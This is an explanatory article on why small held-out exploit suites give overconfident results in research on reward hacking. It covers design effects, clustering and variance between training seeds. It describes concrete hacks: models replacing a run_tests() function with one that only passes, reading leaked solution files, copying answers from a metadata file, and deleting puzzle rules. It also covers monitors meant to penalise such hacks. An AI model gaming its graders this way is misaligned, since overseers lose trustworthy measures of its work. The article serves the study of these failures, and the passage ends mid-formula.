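# Why small exploit suites make held-out overfitting severe for reward-hacking research

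## How anti-hacking training is tested on held-out exploits

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a response, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Reward hacking is getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. Researchers have devised training methods to prevent it, and they test those methods on scoring flaws that they left out of the training.

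Tests on held-out exploits often use only a few task settings, and a team may reuse the same ones many times while it is still changing its method. This can lead to held-out overfitting, where choosing methods by their test scores produces gains on the test that do not appear on new material.

### A model that replaces its own tests

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a clean case of reward hacking. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. A response earned 3 points if its code passed every test case and half a point if the code compiled. They mentioned in each problem statement that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution.

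The model wasn't told in the prompt that it could write its own `run_tests()` function, but it could, and its version then replaced the real one. A `run_tests()` containing only `pass` checks nothing and raises no error, so any code that compiles gets the full 3.5 points.

*Steering RL Training* (December 2025), an earlier blog post on the environment by the same three researchers, reports that hacks and attempted hacks made up 0.09% of responses before training. In every run they observed, the model was hacking within about 80 to 100 training steps. The trained models' hacking rate, the share of responses that use the exploit, was about 79% on test problems.

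The researchers count a response as a hack only if its code passes the model's own tests and fails the real ones. This excludes responses that overwrite the tests but still solve the problem correctly. In the earlier experiments, these made up another 14% of responses, and counting them would have put the hacking rate near 93%.

### Exploit environments, exploit types and held-out suites

An exploit environment is a task setting with a known scoring flaw, built so that software can detect use of the flaw. The LeetCode setting qualifies because the researchers keep the real tests and can run them alongside the model's version. In the formal definition from *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), the designer lists the hacks in advance. Each hack is a function of what the model observes and does, equal to 1 if the action triggers the hack and 0 otherwise. A software wrapper around the original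 task handles every action, so it can evaluate these functions exactly, without anyone having to judge transcripts.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) adapts 89 command-line tasks from an existing benchmark. It adds a folder to each task's file system containing the reference solution and the grading tests, plus a note that the folder is off limits. File watchers log every access to the folder. Every logged access is real, but the log misses cheating by other means, so the measured rates are lower bounds on how often cheating occurs.

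Those 89 environments contain only two exploit types, reading a leaked solution and reading leaked tests. An exploit type is a kind of scoring flaw, and many environments may share one. Similarly, in *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a dataset of 331 hackable environments, one category, labeled "hollow implementation", appears in 2,243 of 3,632 recorded exploits. The number of environments can therefore overstate a test's variety.

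How often a model uses one type of exploit poorly predicts how often it will use another. Roth and Efroni's team ran four models on their own leaked-files benchmark and on two other reward-hacking benchmarks, ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task description and only special-casing can pass them, all four models hacked at least 78% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, none hacked more than 2%. One model, GLM-5.2, hacked the most on the leaked-files benchmark and the least on ImpossibleBench. Averaging these results into one "hacking rate" would not be meaningful, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, advises against pooling distinct mechanisms for similar reasons.

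A held-out suite is the set of exploit environments that researchers keep out of training to test whether a method generalizes. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* splits its environments by exploit type. The group wrote about 750 coding problems with 26 exploit types, each with its own faulty grading program, then fine-tuned models on 13 of the types and tested them on the other 13. The training taught models to hack, but the same kind of split can test training meant to prevent hacking. After training, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models exploited the held-out types in about 25% of cases without being asked to, compared with below 5% for the Qwen models. How far a habit carries over evidently depends on the model as well as on the exploits.

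### Why the training exploits are not enough

A developer who knows about a scoring flaw can often just fix it, so anti-hacking training is most useful against flaws nobody has noticed yet. Testing on the exploits used in training doesn't measure how well it works against those.

Measuring only the exploit that was penalised in training can make a model appear to have stopped cheating when it has switched to another exploit. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained a model on a number puzzle that allowed three kinds of cheating. They penalised only one, in which the model replaced the checking function with one that always passes. The model stopped using that exploit, but in about 26% of its responses it instead deleted the rule that it may use each number only once.

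Training against one exploit sometimes partly reduces others. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that a mitigation trained on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) also shortened padded answers from 347 tokens to 178, but lowered the gaming of coding tasks only from 61.3% to 48.2%. Researchers could not have predicted these two results from the sycophancy results alone, which is a reason to measure transfer directly.

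At evaluation, Wong and colleagues replace `run_tests` with one of eleven other function names, on problems the model has not seen in training. This sensibly rules out a model that has only memorised a string. But the underlying flaw is the same as in training, so changing the name does not create a new exploit.

### The levels at which data arise

Results from these tests come in at five levels. Two studies from above fill them very differently:

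| Level | One unit | *Steering RL Training* | Roth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | one answer to one problem | 10 per problem and run | 1 per task, model and prompt |
| Problem | one task to solve | 113 | 89 |
| Environment | one task setting with its scoring flaw | 1 | 89, one per task |
| Exploit type | one kind of flaw | 1 | 2 |
| Training run | one complete training of a model | 3 per method | 1 per model, as released |

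Runs of the same method differ in their seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the training data. *Steering RL Training* has 3 × 113 × 10 = 3,390 test responses for each method it compares, but they cover only one exploit type and three runs.

The first four levels are nested, with responses grouped by problem, problems by environment, and environments by exploit type. Runs cut across these levels, because every trained model can be tested in every environment. The data therefore form a grid with a row for each run, a column for each exploit type, and many responses in each cell. A claim that a method generalizes is about rows and columns outside this grid, meaning future training runs and exploit types that the suite does not contain. Collecting more responses makes the estimates in existing cells more precise but adds no rows or columns.

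*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in practice, distinguishes between how much scores vary across runs with different seeds, across successive checkpoints of a single run, and across prompts within a single evaluation. Researchers easily confuse the three, but only the variation across seeds matters for deciding how many runs are needed to support a claim.

The unit of analysis affects what a significance test means. In the 2025 post, the three researchers averaged the 30 scores for each problem (ten samples from each of three runs) before running a paired test. A small p-value from such a test is evidence that a difference would hold on similar problems for the models already trained, but it provides little evidence about a fourth run. The researchers warned that looking at any single run would often have led to wrong conclusions, and in the later paper they trained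 ten seeds per condition and reported the share of runs that hacked. *EvalSafetyGap* calls for every report on reward hacking to state its unit of analysis, its number of independent runs and its rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, which would let a reader reconstruct most of the table above.

### The tune-and-recheck loop

In practice, researchers test many versions of a method on the held-out suite. A common design uses a monitor, a second program that flags suspected hacks during training, and penalises or discards the flagged responses. Wong and colleagues tried three settings each for how training uses the monitor's flags, how large the penalty is and how readily the monitor flags a response. Combining all of these settings would mean testing 27 variants, before any change to the monitor itself.

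The team then trains a model with one variant and scores it on the held-out suite. The team looks at where the model still hacks, adjusts the method, and repeats the process. Every scoring after the first adjustment is a recheck, meaning an evaluation on a suite whose earlier results have already influenced the method.

Suppose one environment in the suite has a readable answer file, and the first model opens it. A researcher reasonably adds a penalty for opening files outside the task folder, and the next model passes. The training data still contains no problems or test responses from the suite, but the training now reflects the fact that the suite contains a file-reading exploit. The researcher learned this from the first model's score and used it to change the reward.

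A team can also fit its method to the held-out suite without diagnosing any failures. If it keeps the variants that score well and drops the rest, the final method depends on which environments are in the suite, because different environments might have favored a different variant.

Hiding the test items does not prevent overfitting to them. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents in place of human researchers to work on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including reward hacking. Each agent proposes a training method, trains a small model for about 30 minutes and submits the weights to a separate evaluator. The agents never see a test example, but they receive an overall score, a score for each benchmark and a pass or fail on general ability. These results are posted to a leaderboard, which the agents read before making their next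 proposal.

Those results seem to help. When Chen's team removed the forum where agents read one another's findings, the improvement on sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1% of the maximum possible. Each condition was run only once, and the forum carried code as well as scores, so we can't tell from the drop how much the scores alone helped.

The same study kept a further benchmark for each misbehaviour out of the loop. From the leading methods, the researchers then chose the one that scored highest on that benchmark for the final behavioural audits. They acknowledge that this choice turned the held-out benchmark into a validation set, meaning data used to pick among methods, and that only the audits, on which they selected nothing, remained a test. A suite therefore stops being held out once its scores are used to choose a method, even if no one has looked at its contents.

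Statisticians described the problem of overfitting to a holdout set well before anyone trained language models against reward hacking. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) observes that scientific practice is adaptive, meaning that researchers base new analyses on earlier results from the same data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) adds that researchers can easily overfit to a holdout set if they use it repeatedly in this way.

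*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an Alignment Forum post, argues that training directly against a detector of misbehaviour is doomed but that validating against one is a good idea. The post's reason is that validation is closer to trying random ideas until one scores well, and overfits far less in practice. The argument has some merit, since a few numbers per round steer a method much more weakly than a training signal that adjusts the model at every step. But the post draws its comparison from ordinary machine learning, such as image classification, where validation sets commonly hold thousands of items, far more than exploit suites do.

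### A running example

The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. A team has a held-out suite of five exploit environments, each with a different exploit type. It trains one model with each of 20 variants of an anti-hacking method, and marks an environment as "fixed" if the model's hacking rate there falls below a cut-off.

Each of the 20 variants has a 50% chance of appearing fixed on each of the five environments, independently of the other environments and variants, and would have the same chance on a new environment of the same kind. No variant is better than another, but the team does not know this. It has only a yes or no for each variant on each environment, and it plans to publish the variant with the most yeses.

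## Why the number of environments limits what a suite can show

The team in the running example has five exploit environments. Many published suites are about that small if one counts the units that a generalization claim is about, such as exploit types or task families, rather than the problems within them.

In 2024, researchers studied whether reward hacking spreads to new tasks by training GPT-3.5 Turbo on four hackable datasets and testing it on four others. On average, the model hacked the test datasets 2.6 times as often as before training. But the increase was 1 percentage point on one dataset and 19 points on another, so the average depended heavily on which four test datasets the researchers wrote.

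Later suites are often no bigger. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models in one arithmetic environment and used two coding benchmarks to check whether the hacking carried over. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares mitigations in two environments, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* reports hacking rates under 3% on three tasks where ordinary training produced rates up to 100%. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 released models on four families of tasks.

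| Source | Broadest units | What they contain |
|---|---|---|
| Khalifa and colleagues | 1 for training, 2 for testing | an arithmetic puzzle; two coding benchmarks |
| *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* | 2 environments | coding; medical conversation |
| Roth and colleagues | 2 exploit types | 89 command-line tasks |
| *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* | 3 tasks | tasks of different sizes |
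| Thaman | 4 task families | 6 steps per family |
| *Hack-Verifiable Environments* | 4 exploit types | 21 text games |
| *Terminal Wrench* | 11 exploit categories | 331 command-line tasks |
| EleutherAI | 13 exploit types for training, 13 held out | about 750 coding problems |

The bigger suites are also less varied than one would expect from their size. In *Terminal Wrench*, 241 of the 331 tasks come from one source collection. Its 11 categories are so unequal in size that, weighted by frequency, they provide about as much variety as five equally common ones. Pooling suites helps less than one might hope, because some *Terminal Wrench* tasks come from an earlier version of the benchmark that Roth and colleagues adapted.

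### Why responses from one environment resemble each other

EleutherAI's dataset illustrates this limit, because every problem of a given exploit type goes through the same faulty grader. The group also wrote a secure grader, and a response that passes the faulty grader but fails the secure one counts as a suspected hack. The easiest exploits need only a particular string in a comment. In one of the hardest, the submitted code has to change its own test inputs to cases with known answers. The group put hints in the problem descriptions, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages.

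Each type has about 29 problems. A model that has worked out the string trick will probably use it on most of them, and a model that can't manage the input trick will probably fail on nearly all of them. So after a few responses to one type, the rest add little information. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when told to look. With that instruction, the fine-tuned Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B found about 35% of the held-out exploits. An average of 35% could mean that a model finds every type about a third of the time, or that it nearly always finds a third of the types and never finds the others. In the first case, we would expect it to find a fourteenth type about a third of the time. In the second, we would expect it to find that type either nearly always or never.

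*Hack-Verifiable Environments* reports a similar pattern within a single session, where a model that hacks once in a series of games almost always hacks again in later ones. Its leaderboard counts a series of three games as one observation, so the repeats don't count as new evidence.

Environments that share an exploit type can still differ, however. The same benchmark has five games with planted bugs, all of one exploit type, and hacking rates vary widely among them because some bugs are easier to find. A second environment of the same type therefore adds some information, but usually less than one of a new type.

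### The design effect and the effective sample size

The usual measure of this resemblance is the intraclass correlation, written ρ. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, a 2026 paper on nested data, defines it as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters, which here are environments. If the score is 1 for a hack and 0 otherwise, ρ is the variance of the environments' hacking rates divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average rate. It is 0 if every environment has the same rate, and 1 if the model always hacks in some environments and never in the others. If half the environments have a rate of 15% and half have a rate of 85%, ρ is about 0.5.

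To see what ρ does to precision, write σ² for the variance of one response's score, and suppose that any two responses from the same environment have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of m such responses has m terms equal to σ² and m(m − 1) terms equal to ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the environment's average:

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With independent responses the variance would be σ²/m, so the bracket is the factor by which clustering inflates it. Statisticians call this factor the design effect. Averaging over k independent environments of equal size divides the variance by k and leaves the factor unchanged. The effective sample size is the actual number of responses divided by the design effect:

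effective sample size = km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Suppose the team runs 200 prompts in each of its five environments, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.5 = 100.5, so the 1,000 responses have an effective sample size of 1,000/100.5, or about 10. Ten prompts per environment would have given 9.1, and 2,000 would give 9.995. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches but never exceeds k/ρ = 5/0.5 = 10. If the team instead spread the same 1,000 prompts evenly over ten environments, the effective sample size would be 19.8.

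*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) inverts the same relationship to calculate how many correlated judgments are needed to match a given number of independent ones. For a single cluster, the number needed goes to infinity as the target number of independent judgments approaches 1/ρ.

This ceiling matters a great deal for claims that hacking has become rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a test needs 299 prompts for a model with a true harm rate of 1% to have less than a 5% chance of passing with no harmful responses, assuming roughly independent trials. Five environments can supply 299 effective observations only if ρ is below about 0.017 (5/299), and exploit environments are unlikely to be that similar to one another.

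Measured values of ρ in other kinds of language-model evaluation vary enormously:

- *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, found a ρ of 0.258 among responses to the same prompt. With 20 responses per prompt, this reduced 2,400 responses to an effective 407.
- *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each of its rules. Its ρ was between 0.87 and 0.91, which left about 130 effective questions and widened a margin of error of 1.2 points to 7.5. Three leading models that had seemed to differ were then statistically inseparable.
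- In the human preference data that *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* examines, people rarely judged the same prompt twice, and clustering made practically no difference.

The gap that Roth and colleagues found between ImpossibleBench (at least 78%) and EvilGenie (at most 2%) gives a rough idea of ρ for reward hacking. If we treat the two benchmarks as equally weighted environments, even the smallest gap consistent with those figures implies a ρ of about 0.6. Two benchmarks are far too few for a real estimate, and these two may lie at opposite extremes. Still, 0.5 doesn't look pessimistic for a suite that mixes exploit types.

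### Comparing two models in the same environments

The calculation so far applies to a single model's average hacking rate. A comparison between two models can be much more precise if both face the same environments, because an environment that tempts both equally doesn't affect the difference between them. *Who Gets Named* notes that because every model in its data answered every prompt, applying the design effect to comparisons between models would correct in the wrong direction.

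The difference between conditions may still vary from one environment to another. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of coding assistants, accounts for this by calculating ρ from the paired differences. The formulas stay the same, but ρ now measures how much of the variation in those differences lies between tasks.

The Reward Hacking Benchmark, for example, has four families of tasks, covering data pipelines, log forensics, performance optimization and the reconstruction of data from several files. The model works as an agent with a command line and Python, and it can do each task honestly or find a shortcut. In one log-forensics task, the honest route takes about eight tool calls, but OpenAI's o3 found a metadata file that contained the answers and copied them in two calls.

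Thaman compares two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and pretraining data. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on supervised examples, hacked 0.6% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, hacked 13.9% of the time. The difference is 13.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9 to 17.4. For that interval, each step and each chain (a sequence of steps that the model must complete in order) counts as one observation.

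It is worth checking what these numbers are percentages of. Thaman ran ten instances per family and five chains at each of seven lengths. If an instance covers all six steps, each model has 4 × 10 × 6 = 240 steps plus 35 chains, or 275 observations. The published intervals fit this count. Two hacks in 275 give an exact interval of 0.1% to 2.6%, the one reported for V3, and 38 in 275 give 10.0% to 18.5%, the one reported for R1-Zero. (Two in 275 is 0.7%, however, not 0.6%.)

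The rates for individual families do not fit:

| Task family | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data pipelines | 0.4% | 12.1% | 11.7 |
| Log forensics | 0.8% | 14.0% | 13.2 |
| Performance optimization | 0.7% | 15.8% | 15.1 |
| Multi-file reconstruction | 0.5% | 13.5% | 13.0 |

With 60 steps in a family, a single hack would give a rate of 1.7%, so V3 could not have scored 0.4% or 0.8%. Even allowing for rounding and assuming only one hack per family, V3's four rates require at least 657 observations in total. Either the families include runs that the stated design leaves out, or some of the percentages are wrong. Thaman promised to release the execution logs, and their raw counts should show which is true.

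If the percentages are right, we can redo the comparison without knowing the denominators by treating the four families as the units. The differences average 13.25 points, with a standard deviation of 1.40. Dividing by the square root of four gives a standard error of 0.70. With four observations, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 3.18 rather than the usual 1.96, so the interval runs from 11.0 to 15.5 points, well above zero.

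This interval is narrower than the published one, even though it rests on four observations instead of 275, because the four differences agree unusually well. If each family had only 60 steps per model, chance alone should have scattered the differences by about 4.6 points. Either the families had more observations than that, or the close agreement is partly luck and the narrower interval isn't good evidence of greater precision. Four differences are too few to estimate the spread well, and the true standard deviation could plausibly be as large as 5.2 points. Even then, a difference of 13 points would be about five standard errors from zero.

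Thaman puts the probability that all four gaps would point the same way by chance below 1 in 100,000, assuming independence. This figure is less secure. It must rely on the counts within families, because if each gap were equally likely to point either way, all four would agree one time in eight. With only four families, a test based purely on direction can't reach the usual 5% threshold, however large the effect is.

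A large average difference can vary widely between exploit types. On the leaderboard of *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, GLM-5.1 hacked in 25.9% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 8.5%, a gap of 17.4 points, which is bigger than the gap between the DeepSeek models. The gap was 10.0 points for reading a hidden solution, 0 for exploiting a planted bug, 57.1 for reading an opponent's prompt and 2.8 for editing it. The same calculation gives an interval from about −25 to 60 points. GLM-5.1 hacked more on this benchmark, but most of the gap comes from one exploit type, and we can't tell from four types which model would hack more on a fifth.

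The interval does not reflect some limits of the DeepSeek result. The two models differ in their whole post-training, not just in the use of reinforcement learning, and each comes from a single training run. The four families are also less separate than four independently built benchmarks would be, because Thaman wrote them all to the same plan, which starts with taking in data and ends with testing robustness.

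### A sample of environments or a fixed list

Using families or exploit types as the units assumes that the ones tested represent others. Some researchers would reject that assumption because nobody chose the environments at random. The environments are a list, and researchers can measure a model's behaviour on that list very precisely.

In 1973, Herbert Clark described the same problem in psychology and called it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Experimenters tested people on a handful of words, treated those words as if they were the whole language, and drew conclusions about language in general. Some of those conclusions held only for the words they had chosen.

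*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) applies the same criticism to GSM-Symbolic, a well-known test of mathematical reasoning. GSM-Symbolic turns 100 school mathematics problems into templates, with 50 variants of each made by changing names and numbers. The original paper reported that language models consistently did worse on the variants than on the original problems. Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the models, let baseline difficulty vary from template to template, and estimated uncertainty by resampling whole templates instead of individual questions. Only 8 of the 20 models then showed a statistically significant change. The benchmark had 5,000 questions but only 100 templates, and most exploit suites have fewer than 100 environments.

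The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a result by the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues that whether to adjust for clustering depends on how researchers sampled the data and assigned the treatments, not on correlation within clusters alone. In a typical exploit suite, every model faces every environment, so assignment creates no clustering by environment. Whether to adjust therefore depends on whether the environments are meant to represent others.

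The margin of error depends heavily on whether the environments are treated as a fixed list or as a sample. Take the team's 1,000 responses again, with ρ at 0.5 and an average hacking rate of 50%. If the five environments are a fixed list, only the variation within them counts, and the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. If they are a sample, the team has only five environment averages to work with, and the margin is about 44 points. Both margins are correct, but they apply to different rates. The first applies to the hacking rate in these five environments, which is about 50%. The second applies to the average rate across environments of the same kind, which is probably somewhere between 6% and 94%.

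A fixed list can be useful. For example, a developer that knows of five flaws in its training tasks but can't repair them yet may only want to know whether a new model exploits those five. More prompts help with that. Reporting each environment separately would also help, since an average of 50% can hide a flaw that the model exploits every time.

A held-out suite, by contrast, is meant to represent undiscovered flaws, and researchers defeat that purpose if they treat it as a fixed list when they calculate uncertainty. A paper that claims its method generalizes therefore needs to report the uncertainty interval that treats the suite as a sample, even though that interval is wide.

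The objection that nobody drew the environments at random is valid, but it is a reason for more caution, not for using the narrower interval. Designers build the exploits that they can think of and that their software can detect. For instance, all four exploit types in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* work through files that the designers planted. Exploits written by one team probably resemble each other more than they resemble whatever a future model will find. If so, the variation among them understates the variation that matters. Kaur treats this as separate from having enough data. A test's inputs must also represent the conditions of use, and success on the test must extend beyond its own items. Adding prompts helps only with the amount of data.

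Common corrections for clustering need many clusters, and *GYROval* gives about 50 as a standard minimum. It reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests with a nominal 5% error rate produce false positives 8% to 12% of the time. Comparing environment averages with a t-interval, as in the DeepSeek calculation, works better with few environments, but it assumes that the differences are roughly normally distributed, and four or five values are too few to check that.

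Some researchers treat benchmarks as random for a more practical reason. *DEPART* (2026) analyses seven language models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages and models the tendency of particular models to suit particular benchmarks as random variation. Estimating each of the hundreds of combinations separately would have overfitted the data. Treating them as random pulls poorly supported estimates towards zero, which makes them more stable. This works with 18 benchmarks, but four or five environments are too few to determine reliably how far to pull the estimates.

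## How much hacking rates differ between training runs

The team in the running example trains one model with each variant. A second run of the same variant with a different seed could produce a very different hacking rate. Adding environments to the suite would not reveal this, because the team would still be testing only one model per variant.

### Why runs of the same method end up far apart

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model produces. In the LeetCode setting of *Steering RL Training*, each training step covers 16 problems with 16 responses each, or 256 in total. At the initial rate of 0.09%, a hack or attempted hack appears about once every four steps. Some runs will therefore have one in the first step, and about one run in ten will have none in the first ten steps.

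Once the model produces a successful hack, training strengthens it quickly. The researchers used GRPO, an algorithm that compares each response with the others to the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from the response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that response. Suppose one of 16 responses overwrites the tests and earns 3.5 points, while the other 15 fail and earn half a point each for compiling. The hack's advantage is then 3.9. If eight of the others had solved the problem honestly, it would be only 0.9. Hacks are therefore reinforced most on problems that the model can't yet solve, which may be why fewer runs hacked when the researchers later used easier problems.

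Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived a condition for hacking to spread. Let q be the share of hacks among the responses that the scoring program accepts. They show that q grows whenever

L + qD > 0

Here D measures how differently hacks and correct responses affect the model's parameters, and it is never negative. L is positive if learning to prefer correct responses over rejected ones also makes the model favour hacks over correct responses, and negative if it does the opposite. The term qD grows as hacks become more common, so hacking can lead to more hacking.

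If L is negative, the condition implies a tipping point at q = −L/D. With L = −0.1 and D = 1, for example, the share of hacks shrinks if it is below 10% and grows if it is above. Two runs of the same method could fall on opposite sides of that point just because one produced a few more hacks early on. This is a simplification, since Moya and colleagues leave random sampling out of their analysis, and L and D change as the model trains. But it explains how runs could end up either near zero or far above it, with few in between.

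The point at which hacking starts also varies between runs. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 runs in the LeetCode setting and a related one, where the model can hard-code the answers to visible example tests. It defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses hack. For each of eight training recipes, it split ten runs into two groups of five and used the median onset of one group to predict that of the other. The predictions were off by 24% on average. Some of this error comes from the second group, which is just as small a sample, so the error against the true median is probably nearer 17%. Five runs per recipe also ranked the eight recipes only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.67.

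If a team stops training at a fixed step, runs that start hacking at different times end with different hacking rates. One run may show no hacking only because training stopped 50 steps before it would have started.

The seed can affect hacking partly by changing the order of the training problems. Deng and colleagues used a simulator to choose four orderings that it predicted would delay hacking. In real training, hacking began 97% later on average with these orderings than with four standard ones. Random shuffles presumably differ from one another less than deliberately designed orderings do, but a seed that puts many hard problems early may still make hacking start sooner.

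### Three runs per intervention

For the 2025 post, the three researchers trained models with each intervention for 200 steps, using three seeds. Every run without an intervention hacked. With an intervention, most runs either did not hack or reached hacking rates of 40% to 60%. The runs without an intervention therefore give little idea of how much hacking rates vary under partly effective methods, which researchers most need to compare.

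One intervention used a 90% accurate monitor, which the researchers made by flipping a random 10% of the true labels. A flagged response lost the 3 points for correctness. The hacking rate after training averaged 15% across three runs, one of which had hacked.

According to the post, a few hacks in one run with this setup went unpenalised by chance around step 50, and their average reward rose above the average for all responses. By about step 100, hacks made up 20% of responses. A hack then earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points on average, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary failed attempt, so training kept favouring hacks over failures. Hacking did not spread in the other two runs, which had the same penalty and error rate.

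Suppose the three final rates were 0%, 0% and 45%, which fits both the average and the usual size of a breakout. Their standard deviation is 26 points, and dividing by √3 gives a standard error of 15. With three observations, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30, so the interval is 15 ± 64.5 points, or from about −50% to 80%. A hacking rate can't be negative. The calculation assumes roughly normal data, and these rates are far from normal, but no better formula could extract much more information from three runs.

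The post compares this result with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The probe was only 80% accurate during training, yet none of its three penalty runs hacked. The researchers concluded that the probe had outperformed a more accurate monitor, and suggested that it might be detecting early signs of hacking. They may be right, but counted by runs, the difference is one hacked run out of three against none out of three, the smallest possible when only one of the six runs hacked.

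The same problem affects the comparison between penalties and screening (dropping flagged responses from training). In the post, four screening runs and one penalty run had hacking rates above 20%. If each method had 15 runs (five monitors with three seeds each) and the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in three.

### Why the paired test gives such small margins

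The researchers judged an intervention partly by whether a model trained with it hacked significantly more often than a model trained without the loophole. They used a paired t-test that counted each problem, rather than each training run, as a separate observation.

If the hacking run had the same 45% chance of hacking on each of the 113 test problems, the averages for individual problems would differ only by chance across the ten samples for each, and the margin of error on the 15% would be about 1 percentage point. If the run always hacked on 45% of the problems and never on the rest, the margin would be about 3 points. The test would therefore give a margin of 1 to 3 points, while the calculation over runs gives 64.5.

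The margins differ so much because the one hacked run can raise the averages of many problems at once. The test over problems treats these increases as separate pieces of evidence, although they all come from the same run.

*Why2Speak* (2026) also shows that a statistically significant effect in one training run can reverse with another seed. It measures how strongly models' behaviour depends on their written reasoning, using models trained with two different rewards. With a reward for accuracy, three seeds gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, each significant when compared with controls from its own run.

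### Ten runs per setting

For their November 2026 paper, Wong and colleagues moved to ten seeds and doubled training in the coding environment to 400 steps. They generally count a run as hacked once hacks outnumber correct responses. The paper draws on 670 runs, each of which took about 8 to 12 hours on one H200, a high-end Nvidia chip, so ten seeds for a single setting took roughly 80 to 120 chip-hours.

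The extra runs changed at least one conclusion. In 2025, the researchers screened with the true labels, which removes every response that meets their definition of a hack. The hacking rate averaged 0.9% over three runs, and they counted the method as a success. In the new experiments, the model hacked in four of ten runs. Screening had left in responses that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem, and the model kept learning from them to overwrite tests.

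If 40% of runs break out, three runs will all stay clean about 22% of the time (0.6³), so the earlier result didn't require unusual luck. The longer training may also have contributed, since some of the 2025 runs might have broken out after step 200. The researchers had noticed hacking rising slowly in those runs. Even ten runs leave a lot of uncertainty, since four breakouts in ten runs is compatible with a true breakout rate anywhere from 12% to 74%.

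Longer training does not necessarily make hacking rates converge across runs. On an easier set of problems, where some runs stayed clean, Wong and colleagues extended all ten runs from 400 to 800 steps. Each seed's hacking rate barely changed, so the clean runs were apparently not just slower to start hacking.

Runs varied much less in another of the paper's environments, where the model writes short biographies. The reward counts detail twice, and the model learned to invent facts. At the end of ten unmonitored runs, the average detail score was 0.96 out of 1 and the average correctness score was 0.11, each with a standard error of about 0.01, which implies a standard deviation between runs of only about 0.03. The model could already add a little more detail to any biography, so it didn't need to discover a rare exploit. Variation between runs is probably largest for exploits that the model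 rarely uses at the start, so a team can't assume that the variation it measured in one environment applies to another.

### Runs that hack alike can still differ in other ways

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found a different kind of variation. At the UK AI Security Institute, they tried to reproduce Anthropic's reported finding that models which learn to hack their reward also start to misbehave in unrelated situations. They taught open-weight models about three exploits through invented documents, then trained each model on hackable coding problems with two seeds.

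Both runs of Olmo-7B learned to hack. On a misalignment test called Frame Colleague, one run misbehaved in 65% of cases and the other in 39%. In another setting, where the prompt also described the exploits, the two rates were 44% and 71%. If each rate comes from 100 responses, as the whole-number percentages suggest, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the gaps of 26 and 27 points are too large to be explained by chance variation in the responses.

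Some of the gap may come from when the researchers measured. They picked a saved version of each model by hand, from just after hacking peaked. They also saw long runs in which the model learned to hack, collapsed to almost no reward, and then learned to hack again, so a single measurement from such a run depends heavily on when it is taken.

How much runs vary also depends on what researchers measure. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports on three seeds of a 35-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to reason in Greek. All three reasoned entirely in Greek, but the share of responses that never gave an answer in the requested format ranged from 3% to 41%, and accuracy varied more between seeds than between any of the study's training recipes. According to the paper, comparing recipes reliably would take about 11 seeds per recipe for the study's largest effect, 6.3 points, and about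 40 for an effect of 3.2 points.

### The variance of a suite average

The previous section's formulas covered one trained model. To cover several training runs, we can split the variation in scores into parts. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) similarly splits the variation in multilingual test scores into differences between languages and differences between repeated evaluations within a language. An exploit suite needs four parts because we test every run in every environment.

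Suppose a team trains R runs of one method and collects m responses from each run in each of k environments. It treats each score as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the run, an effect of the environment, an effect of that particular combination, and the luck of the individual response. If these effects are independent, the variance of the suite average is

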